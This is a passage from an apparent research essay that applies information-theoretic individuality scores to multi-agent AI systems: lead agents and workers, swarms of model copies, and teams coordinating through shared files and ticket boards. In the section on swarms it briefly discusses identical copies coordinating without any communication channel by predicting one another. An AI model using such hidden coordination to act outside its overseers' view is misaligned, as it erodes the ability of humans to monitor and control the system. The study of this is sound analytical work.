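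Rajpal and colleagues avoid this error by estimating probabilities across 10,000 simulations at each point in time, since the mix of species in their model keeps changing. However, this method counts any lasting difference between runs as information the system carries. If an experimenter gives each run of an agent group a different task and the task stays in the agents' contexts, A* will include the information that identifies the task, but it won't if every run has the same task.

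### Prediction and causation

The follower has an A* of 0.705 although its memory, α, is 0. Its successive states resemble each other because they have a common cause, the slowly changing environment. A system with an α of 1.45 and no outside influence has the same A*, but there the present state produces the next. As with the follower and the coin, A* alone does not distinguish the two. A long record could, because states two steps apart match 93% of the time for the follower and 90% for the system with a memory.

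The colonial score can also tell them apart, but only if the record of the environment includes the common cause and the system and environment sometimes differ. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) gives an example in which a variable Z copies Y, while X is correlated with Y but has no effect on Z. As the correlation becomes perfect, I(X;Z) rises to one bit and I(Y;Z|X) falls to 0, so these measures attribute Y's entire effect to X. If X is the system, Y the environment and Z the system's next state, the two quantities are A* and nC respectively. When the system and environment always match, the rules "repeat yourself" and "copy the environment" produce identical records, so no calculation from the record can distinguish them.

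Another of Ay's examples is the same as the follower and its environment apart from two minus signs, with the follower's β and the environment's memory set to the same strength. At strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, nC is 0.153, 0.327, 0.165 and 0.038. As the strength increases, the follower depends more on its environment, but its environmental determination, nC, rises and then falls towards 0. A low nC therefore doesn't show that the follower is independent, just as it didn't for the tornado in constant weather.

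An intervention can distinguish the follower from the system with a memory. The experimenter sets the system's state by a coin toss, leaves the environment alone and observes the system's next state. The follower's next state carries 0 bits of information about the toss, while that of the system with a memory carries 0.705 bits. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) states the general condition that setting a variable and observing it yield the same probabilities only if the dependence is a direct influence, with no confounding common cause. Simoes (2024) describes misleading causal interpretations as a common problem with standard information measures, and mentions selection bias as well as common causes. Analysing only the runs in which an agent group finished its task risks selection bias.

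An observer who knows the mechanism can make part of the correction by calculation. Before measuring how much the system's states predict, Ay merges those that have the same effect under the mechanism. For the follower, this moves all 0.705 bits from A* to nC and leaves the total unchanged. But in the two-unit model the correction is all or nothing. The slightest memory makes the system's two states distinguishable and returns the full 0.705 bits to A*, even though a coin-toss intervention would show almost no effect.

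*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared recorded and interventional scores in a less artificial setting. Albantakis evolved neural networks with at most four hidden units to follow a path marked with turn signals. The signals had fixed meanings in one version of the task, but in two harder versions the meanings changed from trial to trial, so a network could benefit from remembering them. For the 97 of the 150 networks that completed every path, Albantakis calculated versions of A* and A from activity during the task and again from perturbations that set the networks to all their possible states.

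The recorded A, which conditioned on four steps of sensor input, was near 0 in the simple task and about 1 bit in the harder ones. It hardly varied between networks evolved for the same task, while the interventional version varied substantially. The interventional scores were also higher, partly because the perturbations produced a wider spread of states than the task did. The correlation between recorded and interventional scores was 0.70 for A and 0.78 for A*, so the recorded scores approximate the interventional ones fairly well but can't replace them. Albantakis also notes that the recorded scores depend on the task environment and are not intrinsic properties of the agent.

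Interventions do not always show whether the system or its environment caused an effect. If an experimenter sets the lamp by a coin toss and somebody else presses the button at random, the lamp's A* is still 0, even though its state clearly affects what happens next. *Autonomy* concludes that we cannot attribute such combined effects to the system or the environment alone. Interventions are at least practical for groups of AI agents, because an experimenter can replace one agent's context with one from another run, leave the shared files as they were, and see what changes.

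### What the theory leaves undone

In 2014 Krakauer and colleagues presented their work as an automatic procedure for extracting individuals from data. They are more modest in their 2020 paper, where they write that they have not provided an optimal algorithm for identifying individuals and leave it for future work. They say their aim was to offer different "windows" on individuality, not to find the best partition. They assume that accurate measurement is possible at any scale. They do not explain how to pick the best variables or what mechanisms would generate high scores, and they leave out the error correction that lets information survive from one generation to the next.

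They also believe that an observer can rarely know the right variables and time scale in advance, and they expect the search for individuals to support some choices over others. That search would be large, since twenty variables allow more than a million possible boundaries even with the time step and level of detail fixed. With AI agents, an observer can start from a much shorter list of boundaries because the software already separates contexts, messages and files.

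## Orchestrator-worker systems: a calculation

An orchestrator-worker system has three obvious boundaries to score, one around the lead agent, one around a worker, and one around both. Scoring them requires a model of what each agent keeps from one step to the next. Developers of these systems document most of this information.

### How the lead and its workers keep state

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and manages the state. Whoever writes the harness therefore decides what each agent remembers.

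*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) is one of the fuller accounts. It describes the Research feature built by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A lead agent plans how to answer a user's query and saves the plan to an external memory, because the system cuts off any context window longer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). It then starts several workers and gives each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits to its task. The workers search in parallel and return their findings. The lead combines these, decides whether it needs more research, and may refine its strategy or start more workers. At the time, the lead had to wait for each set of workers to finish, so it could not steer them midway.

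The workers depended heavily on these briefings. When the lead gave only short instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one worker investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

By default, workers start with almost no context and retain none. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes workers as stateless unless the developer chooses otherwise, with the lead agent holding all the conversation memory. In Claude Code, a programming agent, Anthropic gives each worker a fresh context without the lead's conversation or the files the lead has read. The worker starts from the lead's summary of the task. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the worker's intermediate steps stay in its own context, and only its final message goes back to the lead. OpenAI's *Subagents* similarly recommends that the lead concentrate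 on requirements and decisions while workers return summaries instead of raw output.

### A lead that only gives orders

The simplest model leaves out the reports. Let L be one bit of the lead's plan, such as which of two explanations to investigate, and let W be the matching bit in the worker's context. One time step is one round of delegation, which suits a lead that waits for its workers. L keeps its value each round with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. The switches represent randomness in the lead's own decisions, since Anthropic finds that agents behave differently between runs even with identical prompts. In each round, W takes the value L had in the previous round. A worker's context ends with its task, so W describes whichever worker fills the role in a given round.

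The scores follow from these assumptions. They are not measurements of a working system.

| Inside the boundary | A* | A | nC | A* per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worker | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| lead | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.531 |
| both | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 |

The lead and the worker have the same organismal score, A*, for different reasons. The lead keeps its plan. The worker is another case of the memoryless follower, because successive workers receive their instructions from that same slowly changing plan. The worker would score 0.531 even if the harness erased its context after every round.

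The lead and the worker differ on the other two scores. The worker's A is 0 because it takes its whole state from the lead, and the lead's nC is 0 because it takes nothing from the worker.

The worker holds the lead's plan from the previous round, which matches the lead's next plan 82% of the time and leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty about it. Knowing the lead's present plan reduces that uncertainty to 0.469 bits, so the lead's colonial score, A, is 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits. Without a worker, A would be 0.531 bits. Delegation lowers A because the worker has an old copy of the lead's plan.

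Interventions also distinguish the lead from the worker. Overwriting the worker's bit changes nothing in the next round. If an experimenter sets the lead's bit by a coin toss, the lead's next state carries 0.531 bits of information about the toss and the worker's carries one full bit. Neither alteration meets Doubrovinski's condition for two separate objects, because changing the lead's bit affects both agents' future states, while changing the worker's affects neither.

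A* is 1 bit for the pair, because the present plan determines what the worker will hold next. This is 0.469 bits more than for the lead alone, and the increase comes entirely from the worker being one round behind. When the lead switches, the worker still holds the old plan, so the pair's next state preserves information that the lead's next state has lost. Adding workers with the same instruction does not increase the total, so with three workers A* is still 1 bit, or 0.25 bits per part.

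Rajpal and colleagues require an informational individual to predict its own future better than any of its parts can predict theirs. The pair passes this test on the raw score, 1.000 against 0.531 for a single agent, but fails it on the per-part score, 0.500 against 0.531. The choice of size penalty can therefore determine whether the system counts as one individual or two. The failure also depends on the assumed probability that the plan survives. The pair's raw score is 1 bit whatever that probability is, but a single agent's score falls as the plan becomes less stable. If the probability were 0.88 instead of 0.9, a single agent would score 0.471 and the pair would pass on both scores.

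Krakauer and colleagues suggest looking for a rise in individuality together with a fall in nC. Here, the result of that test depends on which agent we start from. If we start from the worker, adding the lead raises A* and A and reduces nC from 0.469 to 0, so the lead belongs inside the worker's boundary. If we start from the lead, adding the worker also raises A* and A, but nC is already 0 and cannot fall, so the test does not place the worker inside the lead's boundary.

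### A lead that reads the reports

In Anthropic's research system, the findings can change the strategy. Now suppose W is the worker's report, where 1 means "change course" and 0 means "carry on". The lead's next plan is L′ = L xor W, and the worker takes a new random bit from the outside world each round.

| Inside the boundary | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| worker | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| lead | 0 | 1 | 1 |
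| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lead now behaves like the lamp with the push-button, and the worker's reports act like the presses. For the pair, the present plan and report together determine the next plan, which gives 1 bit of A*. The next report comes from outside, which gives 1 bit of nC. The pair's A* is higher even per part, at 0.5 bits compared with 0 for either agent alone. But nC does not fall when the boundary expands from the lead to include the worker, because the outside world now influences the pair through the worker rather than the lead through the report.

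If a report calls for a change in only one round in ten, the lead scores 0.531 on A*, 1 on A and 0.469 on nC. Its plan then switches about every tenth round, just like the plan of the lead that only gave orders. But the switches now have a cause outside the lead, so what was noise in the earlier model counts towards nC. The pair's A* stays at 1 bit, or 0.5 bits per part, which is higher than the lead's A* once reports change the plan in more than about 11% of rounds.

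The pair can score 1, 1, 1 even if the lead does not combine the reports with its existing plan. If the lead replaces its plan with the latest report, so that L′ = W, it scores 0, 0 and 1, like a worker, but the pair still scores 1 on all three measures. The pair is then the two-slot queue, with bits passing from worker to lead, and its A falls to 0 once the observer also conditions on the previous outside input. If the lead instead updates its plan, the pair's A stays at 1, because the observer cannot infer the starting plan from the latest inputs.

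Real workers receive instructions and return findings, so a fuller model gives the worker two bits. One copies the lead's plan, and the other holds a new finding that may change the plan.

| Reports change the plan | Inside the boundary | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in half of rounds | worker | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| in half of rounds | lead | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| in half of rounds | both | 2 | 2 | 1 |
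| in one round in ten | worker | 0.531 | 0 | 0.938 |
| in one round in ten | lead | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| in one round in ten | both | 1.469 | 1.469 | 0.469 |

When reports change the plan in half of the rounds, the worker looks environmentally determined and the lead looks colonial. These labels depend on the worker keeping nothing of its own and on the lead changing its plan often, in a way that depends on its existing plan. When reports rarely change the plan, the worker still looks environmentally determined, but the lead's three scores are so close that none of the three kinds describes it well.

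The whole system comes closest to organismal individuality, because its boundary contains both the plan and the reports that change it, and its A* exceeds its nC. However, its colonial score, A, is as high as its A*, because nothing in its environment carries information about the plan. The organismal pattern would be clearer if an external file always held an up-to-date copy of the plan and the observer counted that file as environment. In the case of frequent changes, A would then fall from 2 to 1 while A* stayed at 2.

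In the fuller model, "per part" can mean per bit or per agent. With changes in one round in ten, the whole's A* is 0.490 per bit, which is below the lead's 0.531, but 0.734 per agent, which is above it. Rajpal and colleagues avoid this choice because each species in their model is a single variable.

### Workers that remember

Newer systems often let workers keep their state. In Claude Code, the lead can resume most finished workers with their full history, and a developer can give a worker a directory of notes that lasts across conversations. When the worker starts, it receives at most the first 200 lines of the main notes file. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* describes agents that each have a persistent thread and retain their earlier turns when the coordinator sends a follow-up. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says a lead can check back with its workers in the middle of a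 job because they keep this memory.

In the case where the lead only gives orders, we can let the worker keep one bit of private notes that is unrelated to the plan and survives each round with probability 0.9. This doubles the worker's A* to 1.062 and raises its A from 0 to 0.531, while its nC stays at 0.469. The worker now exceeds the lead on both A* and A, and "environmentally determined" no longer describes it well. This holds only if the notes are inside the worker's boundary.

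Claude Code also has forks, which are workers that inherit the full conversation, including the lead's plan and what led to it. A fork and its lead therefore start out more like two members of a copy swarm than like a lead and a newly briefed worker.

### A lead that can be replaced

Anthropic's research agents can pass their work to fresh agents when a context window is nearly full. They summarise what they have done, store the essentials and retrieve the plan later. Replacing the lead agent in this way can change the scores only if part of the plan is lost, because L is the plan and not the program that holds it.

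Suppose a handoff fails in one round in ten and the new lead picks a plan at random. In the model where the lead only gives orders, the plan then matches the previous one 86% of the time instead of 90%, and the lead's A* falls from 0.531 to 0.416. The worker's A* falls by the same amount, although the worker itself has not changed.

The lead can also write much of the plan into a program instead of keeping it itself. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* calls such a program a dynamic workflow. The program runs many agents in the background and combines their results. A fixed program, like fixed weights, adds nothing to A* within a single run, even though it determines what every worker does.

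### A human who sets the plan

Products differ in how much of the plan the lead decides. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, its coding agent Codex starts workers only when the user explicitly asks for them. Suppose the user also decides the plan in every round, and the user's instruction stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.9. The lead copies the instruction, and the worker copies the lead.

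The lead now scores 0.531, 0 and 0.469, the same as the worker did when the lead made the decisions. For the lead and worker together, A* is still 1 bit, so the organismal score does not show that someone else has taken charge. The change is visible in the other two scores, with A falling from 1 to 0.469 and nC rising from 0 to 0.469. If the observer also takes the user's previous instruction into account, A falls to 0.

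Counting the user as part of the system raises A* to 1.469 and returns nC to 0. By Krakauer and colleagues' criterion, the two agents together with the person who directs them are then a better candidate for an individual than the two agents alone.

A user who only starts the process has a less visible effect. In the research system, the plan begins with the query. In the model where the lead reads the reports, the query and all later findings together determine the present plan. A for the lead and worker together would therefore be 0 if the observer's record of the environment included the query and all those findings, but would remain one bit if the record were shorter and left out the query.

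## Swarms of copies: a calculation

A lead agent and its workers have different jobs, but the members of a copy swarm start out interchangeable because they all run the same weights. Those weights add nothing to the three scores as long as they stay fixed.

### Fixed weights have no entropy

Let M be the model's weights, which are constant throughout the data. If the observer puts M inside the boundary, the organismal score becomes I(S′,M;S,M). Because M is constant, H(M) is 0 and the expression reduces to I(S′;S), the score without the weights. If the observer puts M in the environment, A and nC condition on a constant, so they don't change either. Both results hold for any number of copies.

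The weights affect the scores indirectly. They determine how each copy responds to its context, which fixes the probability tables used to calculate the scores. But two different models with the same tables would get the same scores as two copies. Doubrovinski treats a system's dynamical law in a similar way. Every quantity in that theory takes the law as given, so what the law supplies does not count toward individuality.

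The swarm's contexts, inputs and messages remain to be scored. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes sharing weights from sharing context, memory or training rewards. It points out that if training has stopped, shared memory becomes the main or only place where an AI's knowledge and plans can develop.

### Two copies, four arrangements

The table gives the scores for a swarm of two copies. Each copy's context holds one bit, except in the last row, where it holds two. The probabilities come from many runs with random starting states. In the scores for one copy, the other copy is part of the environment. Like the earlier scores, these are calculated, not measured.

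| What the copies do | One copy: A* | A | nC | Both: A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer the same fresh input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| keep separate notes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| take over each other's state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| show which of four versions they run | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, a new random bit arrives at every step and both copies write it into their contexts. Their present contexts contain no information about the next bit, so A* and A are 0. The pair's nC is 1 bit rather than 2 because both copies receive the same bit, which also makes them always agree even though neither affects the other.

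Real copies sample their words at random, so their outputs sometimes differ. If each copy misreads the input one time in ten, independently of the other, the two agree 82% of the time. One copy then has an nC of 0.531 and the pair has 0.742, since a second reading helps to correct the first. If the input also changes slowly, each copy is another memoryless follower, so a swarm working on one slowly changing task can have a fairly high organismal score without communication or memory.

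In the third row, each copy's next state is the other's present state. A copy's present state doesn't predict its own next state, but the two present states together determine both next states, so the pair has an A* of 2 bits although each copy alone has 0. Including the second copy within the boundary raises A* and lowers nC from 1 to 0. Krakauer and colleagues recommend looking for this combination.

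Two copies with separate notes also have a joint A* of 2, so the pair's score does not reveal the exchange. The two rows differ only in the scores of the single copies, and only at this time step. An observer who checks every second step finds each copy back in its old state, so the exchange looks like separate notes.

A longer ring shows more clearly where the boundary belongs. Suppose four copies in a ring each take over the state of the copy to their left. Any three of them have an A* of 2 and an nC of 1, because one of the three takes its state from the copy outside. All four together have an A* of 4 and an nC of 0. A* per copy rises from 0.67 to 1 when the fourth copy is included, and falls to 0.8 if we add a fifth that only answers fresh input. At least against that addition, the ring meets both conditions that Rajpal and colleagues set for an informational individual, because it predicts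 itself better than its parts do and the extra copy makes the prediction worse.

Messages don't always have this effect. If the first copy keeps its bit and the second adopts it, they hold the same bit from then on, and the pair's A* is 1, no more than either copy has alone. An exchange adds to the joint score only while the copies hold different information.

### Four versions of one model

In the last row, the data change but the copies' behaviour does not. Suppose the observer pools runs of four equally likely versions of a model, each run using one version, and each copy's context always shows which version it is running, for instance through a habit of wording. The version is now uncertain, so it carries 2 bits of information. One copy's present state identifies the version and so predicts that copy's next state perfectly, which gives an A* of 2.

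The copy's colonial score, A, is 0 because the other copy also shows the version. So none of the information is unique to the copy, and all 2 bits are shared. Adding a second copy, or a hundredth, leaves A* at 2 bits, so A* per copy falls with each addition.

A can change when the boundary expands to include the last copy. If nothing outside the boundary still shows the version, the 2 bits change from shared information to information unique to the swarm, and A jumps from 0 to 2. If an operator's log outside the boundary records the version, A stays at 0. The log doesn't affect the swarm, so the jump reflects the observer's records more than how the copies work together.

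With a single fixed version, the same contexts would never vary and every score would be 0. Data from several versions show whether a copy's state keeps revealing which model it came from, which matters for tracing an unknown agent to its source. Whether the copies form a working unit is closer to what data from one version measure, namely what the copies carry forward through their own activity. An observer can mix the two kinds of data by accident. If an operator replaces one version with another halfway through a long record, the change alone accounts for almost 1 bit of A* in the pooled record.

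Copies that start from one conversation behave like copies of one version. If there are four equally likely conversations, the history gives each copy, and the whole swarm, the same 2 bits. If each copy then adds a permanent one-bit note of its own, one copy has an A* of 3 bits and two copies together have 4 bits, less than the 6 bits they would have if they shared nothing.

Doubrovinski uses algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, and reaches a similar result without pooling any runs. A particular set of weights can contain a lot of this information even though the weights never change. An exact copy adds only a constant number of bits, because a short program can produce the copy from the original.

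### The aspen clone

*The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) compares AI systems with Pando, an aspen clone in Utah. Pando looks like a grove of about 47,000 trees, but they are genetically identical and grow from one root system. Felling one tree leaves the others standing, yet by some estimates the whole is the largest organism on Earth. Kulveit argues that questions about what an AI is doing usually assume a human kind of individual, while in an AI several things could count as the individual, including a single conversation, a set of weights and a character that the weights produce. *The Artificial Self* similarly argues that the instance, the model and the persona are all coherent places to draw the boundary.

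Pando's trees share their genes and their roots, and Kulveit asks about cases where only one of these is shared. A cutting planted far away would have the same genes but no connection to Pando, like a copy of a model that never exchanges anything with the other copies. A branch from a genetically different aspen, grafted onto one of Pando's trunks, would be like a different model that takes part in the swarm's exchange.

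Biologists have reasons to use either criterion. Krakauer and colleagues note in their 2014 preprint that clonal individuals are usually defined by shared genetic ancestry. Their own theory does not use ancestry. Applied to a record of one clone, it would include the graft if the graft's state helps to predict the trees' future, and it would not include the cutting just because of its genes. Identical genes also do not determine how the members of a living clone relate to one another. Ikegami and colleagues report that genetically uniform cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, come to play different informational roles in their community.

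Ancestry can matter for other purposes. If a flaw in the weights makes one copy dangerous, it probably makes the others dangerous too, whether or not they communicate. Kulveit also suggests that copies might coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself.

### How alike the copies' answers are

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured how strongly the outputs of one model's instances correlate. They asked seven open-weight models to judge whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgements in all. On the balanced part of the benchmark, the correlation ρ between two judgements of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

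They convert this into an effective number of independent judgements:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Taking more would hardly help, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 when ρ is 0.50. If many copies made independent errors, as in the first row of the table, together they would recover the input almost perfectly. Real copies tend to misjudge the same items, so adding copies mostly confirms the model's existing tendency on an item.

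This correlation doesn't require any link between the copies. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, put sets of questions to one model 30 to 100 times and looked for groups of questions that it got right or wrong together on each pass. No such groups appeared in twelve runs where each answer had its own random seed, the number that starts the sampling. Groups did appear in all three other runs, where the questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. With enough questions, the test would detect a weak influence spread over many of them, but it would often miss one confined to a few. Within those limits, the instances varied together only when the experimenter gave them something in common. A shared seed is easy to overlook when listing the variables in a swarm's environment.

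A model's answers to the same open-ended request are also similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 such requests, using settings that encourage variety. They measured how close the responses were in meaning using cosine similarity, on which two unrelated responses score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8.

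Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated responses are too easy a comparison. They found that when two responses to the same prompt express different ideas, 20% to 32% of such pairs also score above 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs score above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt.

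Different models also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues' averages for pairs of different models lie between 0.71 and 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and about two percentage points more often if they come from the same company. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. The tasks differ, so the comparison with the ten judgements from one model is loose, but it suggests that different models are also redundant and that copies are an extreme case.

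Mixing models, prompts or tools can still help. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two diverse agents can match or exceed sixteen identical ones. However, they measure how much information the agents provide about the correct answer, not how well the group's state predicts its own future.

### Coordination without a channel

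An experiment in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bears on Kulveit's suggestion. Copies of thirteen models played about 53,000 one-shot games. The copies could not communicate, and each was told only that the other players ran the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, and a score of 0 matched a Nash equilibrium, a standard prediction for players who choose independently.

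In two-player games that reward making the same choice, most copies did better than the equilibrium. In games that reward making different choices, several open-weight models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to pick the same option, but two stronger commercial models did well in almost all the two-player games. *Theory of Scene* (2026) similarly reports that agents with identical prompts completed no episodes when they had to choose different targets and the sampling had no randomness.

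This kind of matching gives copies a practical advantage, but it belongs in the first row of the table. Both copies receive the same game and respond the same way. If an experimenter overwrote one copy's choice, the other copy's choice would not change.

*LoopBench* (2025) arranges 3, 5 or 11 identical agents in a ring and asks each to choose one of two colours that differs from its neighbours' colours, which can't work for everyone in a ring of odd length. In every round, each agent sees its own and its neighbours' earlier choices and can leave itself a note, so one copy's state can affect another's next state, as the third row requires. Testing whether the ring predicts itself better than its members do would require using the recorded choices. Five runs of 15 steps provide too little data to do this for eleven agents, whose colours alone have 2,048 combinations.

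### Classifying a swarm

We can classify each arrangement by comparing the scores of the whole swarm with those of its members. A swarm is environmentally determined when A* and A are near 0 for the whole but nC is not, as should happen with parallel calls on a stream of fresh prompts. It is a set of redundant copies when the whole has no higher an A* than one member. If the members' A* scores simply add up to that of the whole, the copies are separate individuals that happen to share weights. A swarm is one coupled individual when its A* exceeds that sum because the members determine one another's next states.

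The cause of the excess matters, because a shared input can produce a small one. Suppose two copies without memory read an input that stays the same nine times in ten, and each misreads it one time in five. Each copy has an A* of 0.061, but the pair has 0.139, which is more than the sum because two poor readings combine into a better guess about the input. If the observer has recorded the input, the pair's A of 0 shows that the excess comes from it. If not, intervening on one copy's context can show whether it does.

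A swarm can also move from one class to another during a job. Copies that start from the same conversation are redundant at first and become more separate as they read different things. They can become coupled by exchanging findings, but they are redundant again once every copy has the same ones.

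## Teams that work through shared tools and files: a calculation

The copies in a swarm affect one another through messages, if at all. The agents in a tool-mediated team instead leave something in a file, ticket or database, where other agents find it later. This kind of coordination is much older than computers.

### From termite mounds to ticket boards

The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" in 1959, from the Greek words for "mark" and "work", to explain how termites build. When a termite puts down a pellet of soil and saliva, the next termite is more likely to put one in the same place. Termites build pillars, tunnels and ventilation shafts this way, although none of them has a plan or gives orders. The mound is a record of the work so far. It usually outlives the colony, and other termites, sometimes of a different species, may then move in.

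*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) summarises Francis Heylighen's general account, which has four components: an agent that acts, a medium, a trace the action leaves in the medium, and a rule linking traces to later actions. The medium can be a termite mound, a software repository or a wiki page. Programmers used the idea long before language models. *CodeCRDT* (2025) mentions Linda, a 1985 system in which programs coordinated through shared memory, and "blackboard" systems, in which specialised programs worked on a common record of a problem. In teams of language models, the medium may be a shared document, a code repository, a layer of annotations or a task queue, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

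Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a team that coordinated almost entirely through shared tools and files. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. They had no lead agent and no way to message each other. To claim a task, an agent put a text file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. Each session began in a fresh container with no context, so the agents had to learn the state of the project from its code and progress files.

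Other designs combine a shared record with direct messages. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agents that claim tasks from a shared list, where completing one task unblocks those that depend on it. The agents can also message one another, and each agent's mailbox is a file. When the session ends, the software deletes the list of team members but keeps the task list.

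*An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, a program used at OpenAI. Symphony checks a shared ticket board every 30 seconds by default and starts an agent for each open ticket. The agents usually update the tickets themselves and file new ones when they notice further work. Engineers, designers and product managers also file tickets, and people review the results.

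Agents that do not know about each other can coordinate through a shared store. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave two agents complementary halves of an arithmetic problem and gave two others unrelated tasks. Each agent had a store that looked like its own scratch space, and no prompt mentioned other agents. When all four shared one store, both agents in the pair submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version. With private stores, no pair succeeded in either version. One model's agents read another agent's entry in all 50 runs, but in only one of 50 after the experimenters removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. Including a store that no agent rereads can raise A* without helping the team, as with the bystander in the boundary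 example.

### The team and its store

The simplest model has two bits. S is what the team is doing, building (1) or testing (0), and R is an entry in a shared file, "switch" (1) or "stay" (0). In each round the team reads the file and follows it, so S′ = S xor R. We compare many runs with random starting states. In one version the entry never changes. In the other, outsiders replace it with a random one every round, and the observer's record of the environment includes the entry they are about to write. The scores, like those for the other two designs, are calculated from stated assumptions.

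| The entry in the file | Team alone: A* | A | nC | Team and file: A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| persists | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| outsiders rewrite it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both rows, the team taken by itself has the same scores as the lamp, because the entry affects the team as the button affects the lamp. What happens to the file afterwards doesn't affect these scores, which concern only the team's next state.

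If the file is moved inside the boundary, the observer must also predict it. If the entry persists, the present activity and entry determine the next activity and entry, so A* is 2 bits. If outsiders rewrite the entry, the present state still determines the next activity but not the next entry. A* is then 1 bit, and nC remains at 1.

The team therefore looks colonial at the narrow boundary, as the lead did when it read its workers' reports, and organismal at the wide one if the file persists. The test that Krakauer and colleagues suggest places a persistent file inside the boundary, because including it raises A* and A and lowers nC. A file that outsiders rewrite every round fails the test because including it does not lower nC. Between these extremes, the gain depends on how often outsiders intervene. If they randomize the entry in one round in five, the team and file together have an A*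 of 1.531 and an nC of 0.469.

At the wide boundary, A is as high as A*. An up-to-date backup of the file outside the boundary would lower A but not A*, and so would an outside copy of the lead's plan.

In the model, the team remembers what it was doing, but Carlini's agents remembered nothing from one session to the next. If a step is a whole session, a better model has the new agents take their state from the repository (S′ = R) and the old ones merge their work into it (R′ = S xor R). The agents alone then score 0, 0 and 1, which makes them environmentally determined rather than colonial. Together with the repository they score 2, 2 and 0. Replacing every agent each round does not lower these scores.

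### The trap of a single run

An observer who sees only one run of the team that follows a persistent file can get a very different answer. Suppose the file says "switch" throughout. The team alternates between building and testing, so its present activity perfectly predicts its next. Calculated from this run, the team alone has an A* of 1, an A of 1 and an nC of 0. It looks self-sufficient, although it would stop alternating as soon as someone edited the file.

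If the file contains "stay" throughout, the team never changes what it is doing and all three scores are 0. The team follows the same rule in every run, but neither record gives the scores of 0, 1 and 1 that we get across many runs. Within a single run the file doesn't change, so it drops out of the calculation, as the constant weather around the tornado does.

This could easily happen with real teams. Kotliarskyi and colleagues keep the standing instructions for Symphony's agents in one file in the repository, and a record of one project may contain no change to that file. A short record can also miss changes that do occur. If the entry flips about once in a hundred rounds, a long enough record gives the team the correct A* of 0, but a record of 50 rounds has about a 60% chance of containing no flip. An observer can instead compare runs that start with different files, or edit the file during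 a run and see whether the team's behaviour changes.

### Private notes, a shared board and web search

So far the team has read the file without writing to it. If the team also records its present activity there in every round, then R′ = S. Because S′ is still S xor R, the team usually falls into a cycle of two rounds of building and one of testing. If it starts by testing and finds "testing" in the file, it tests forever. The team cannot keep track of two rounds of building by itself, so it relies on the file to find out what it did in the previous round.

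We can compare these private notes with a board that people also use and with a read-only search tool. On the board, a person replaces the team's entry with a random one in half of the rounds. The search tool returns a new random result each round, and the team cannot edit the material the tool searches. In all three cases the team combines its state with what it reads in the same way, so on its own it scores 0, 1 and 1.

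| Inside the boundary | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| team alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| team and its private notes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| team and a board shared with people | 1.189 | 1.500 | 0.811 |
| team and a search tool | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Private notes raise A* by 2 bits and A by 1 bit, and remove nC. In this case the team's environmental determination came from its own past, which it read back from the file. Persistent notes that someone else wrote once and the team only reads would give the same scores, but an intervention distinguishes the two cases. If an experimenter changes what the team is doing, the notes change in the next round only if the team writes them.

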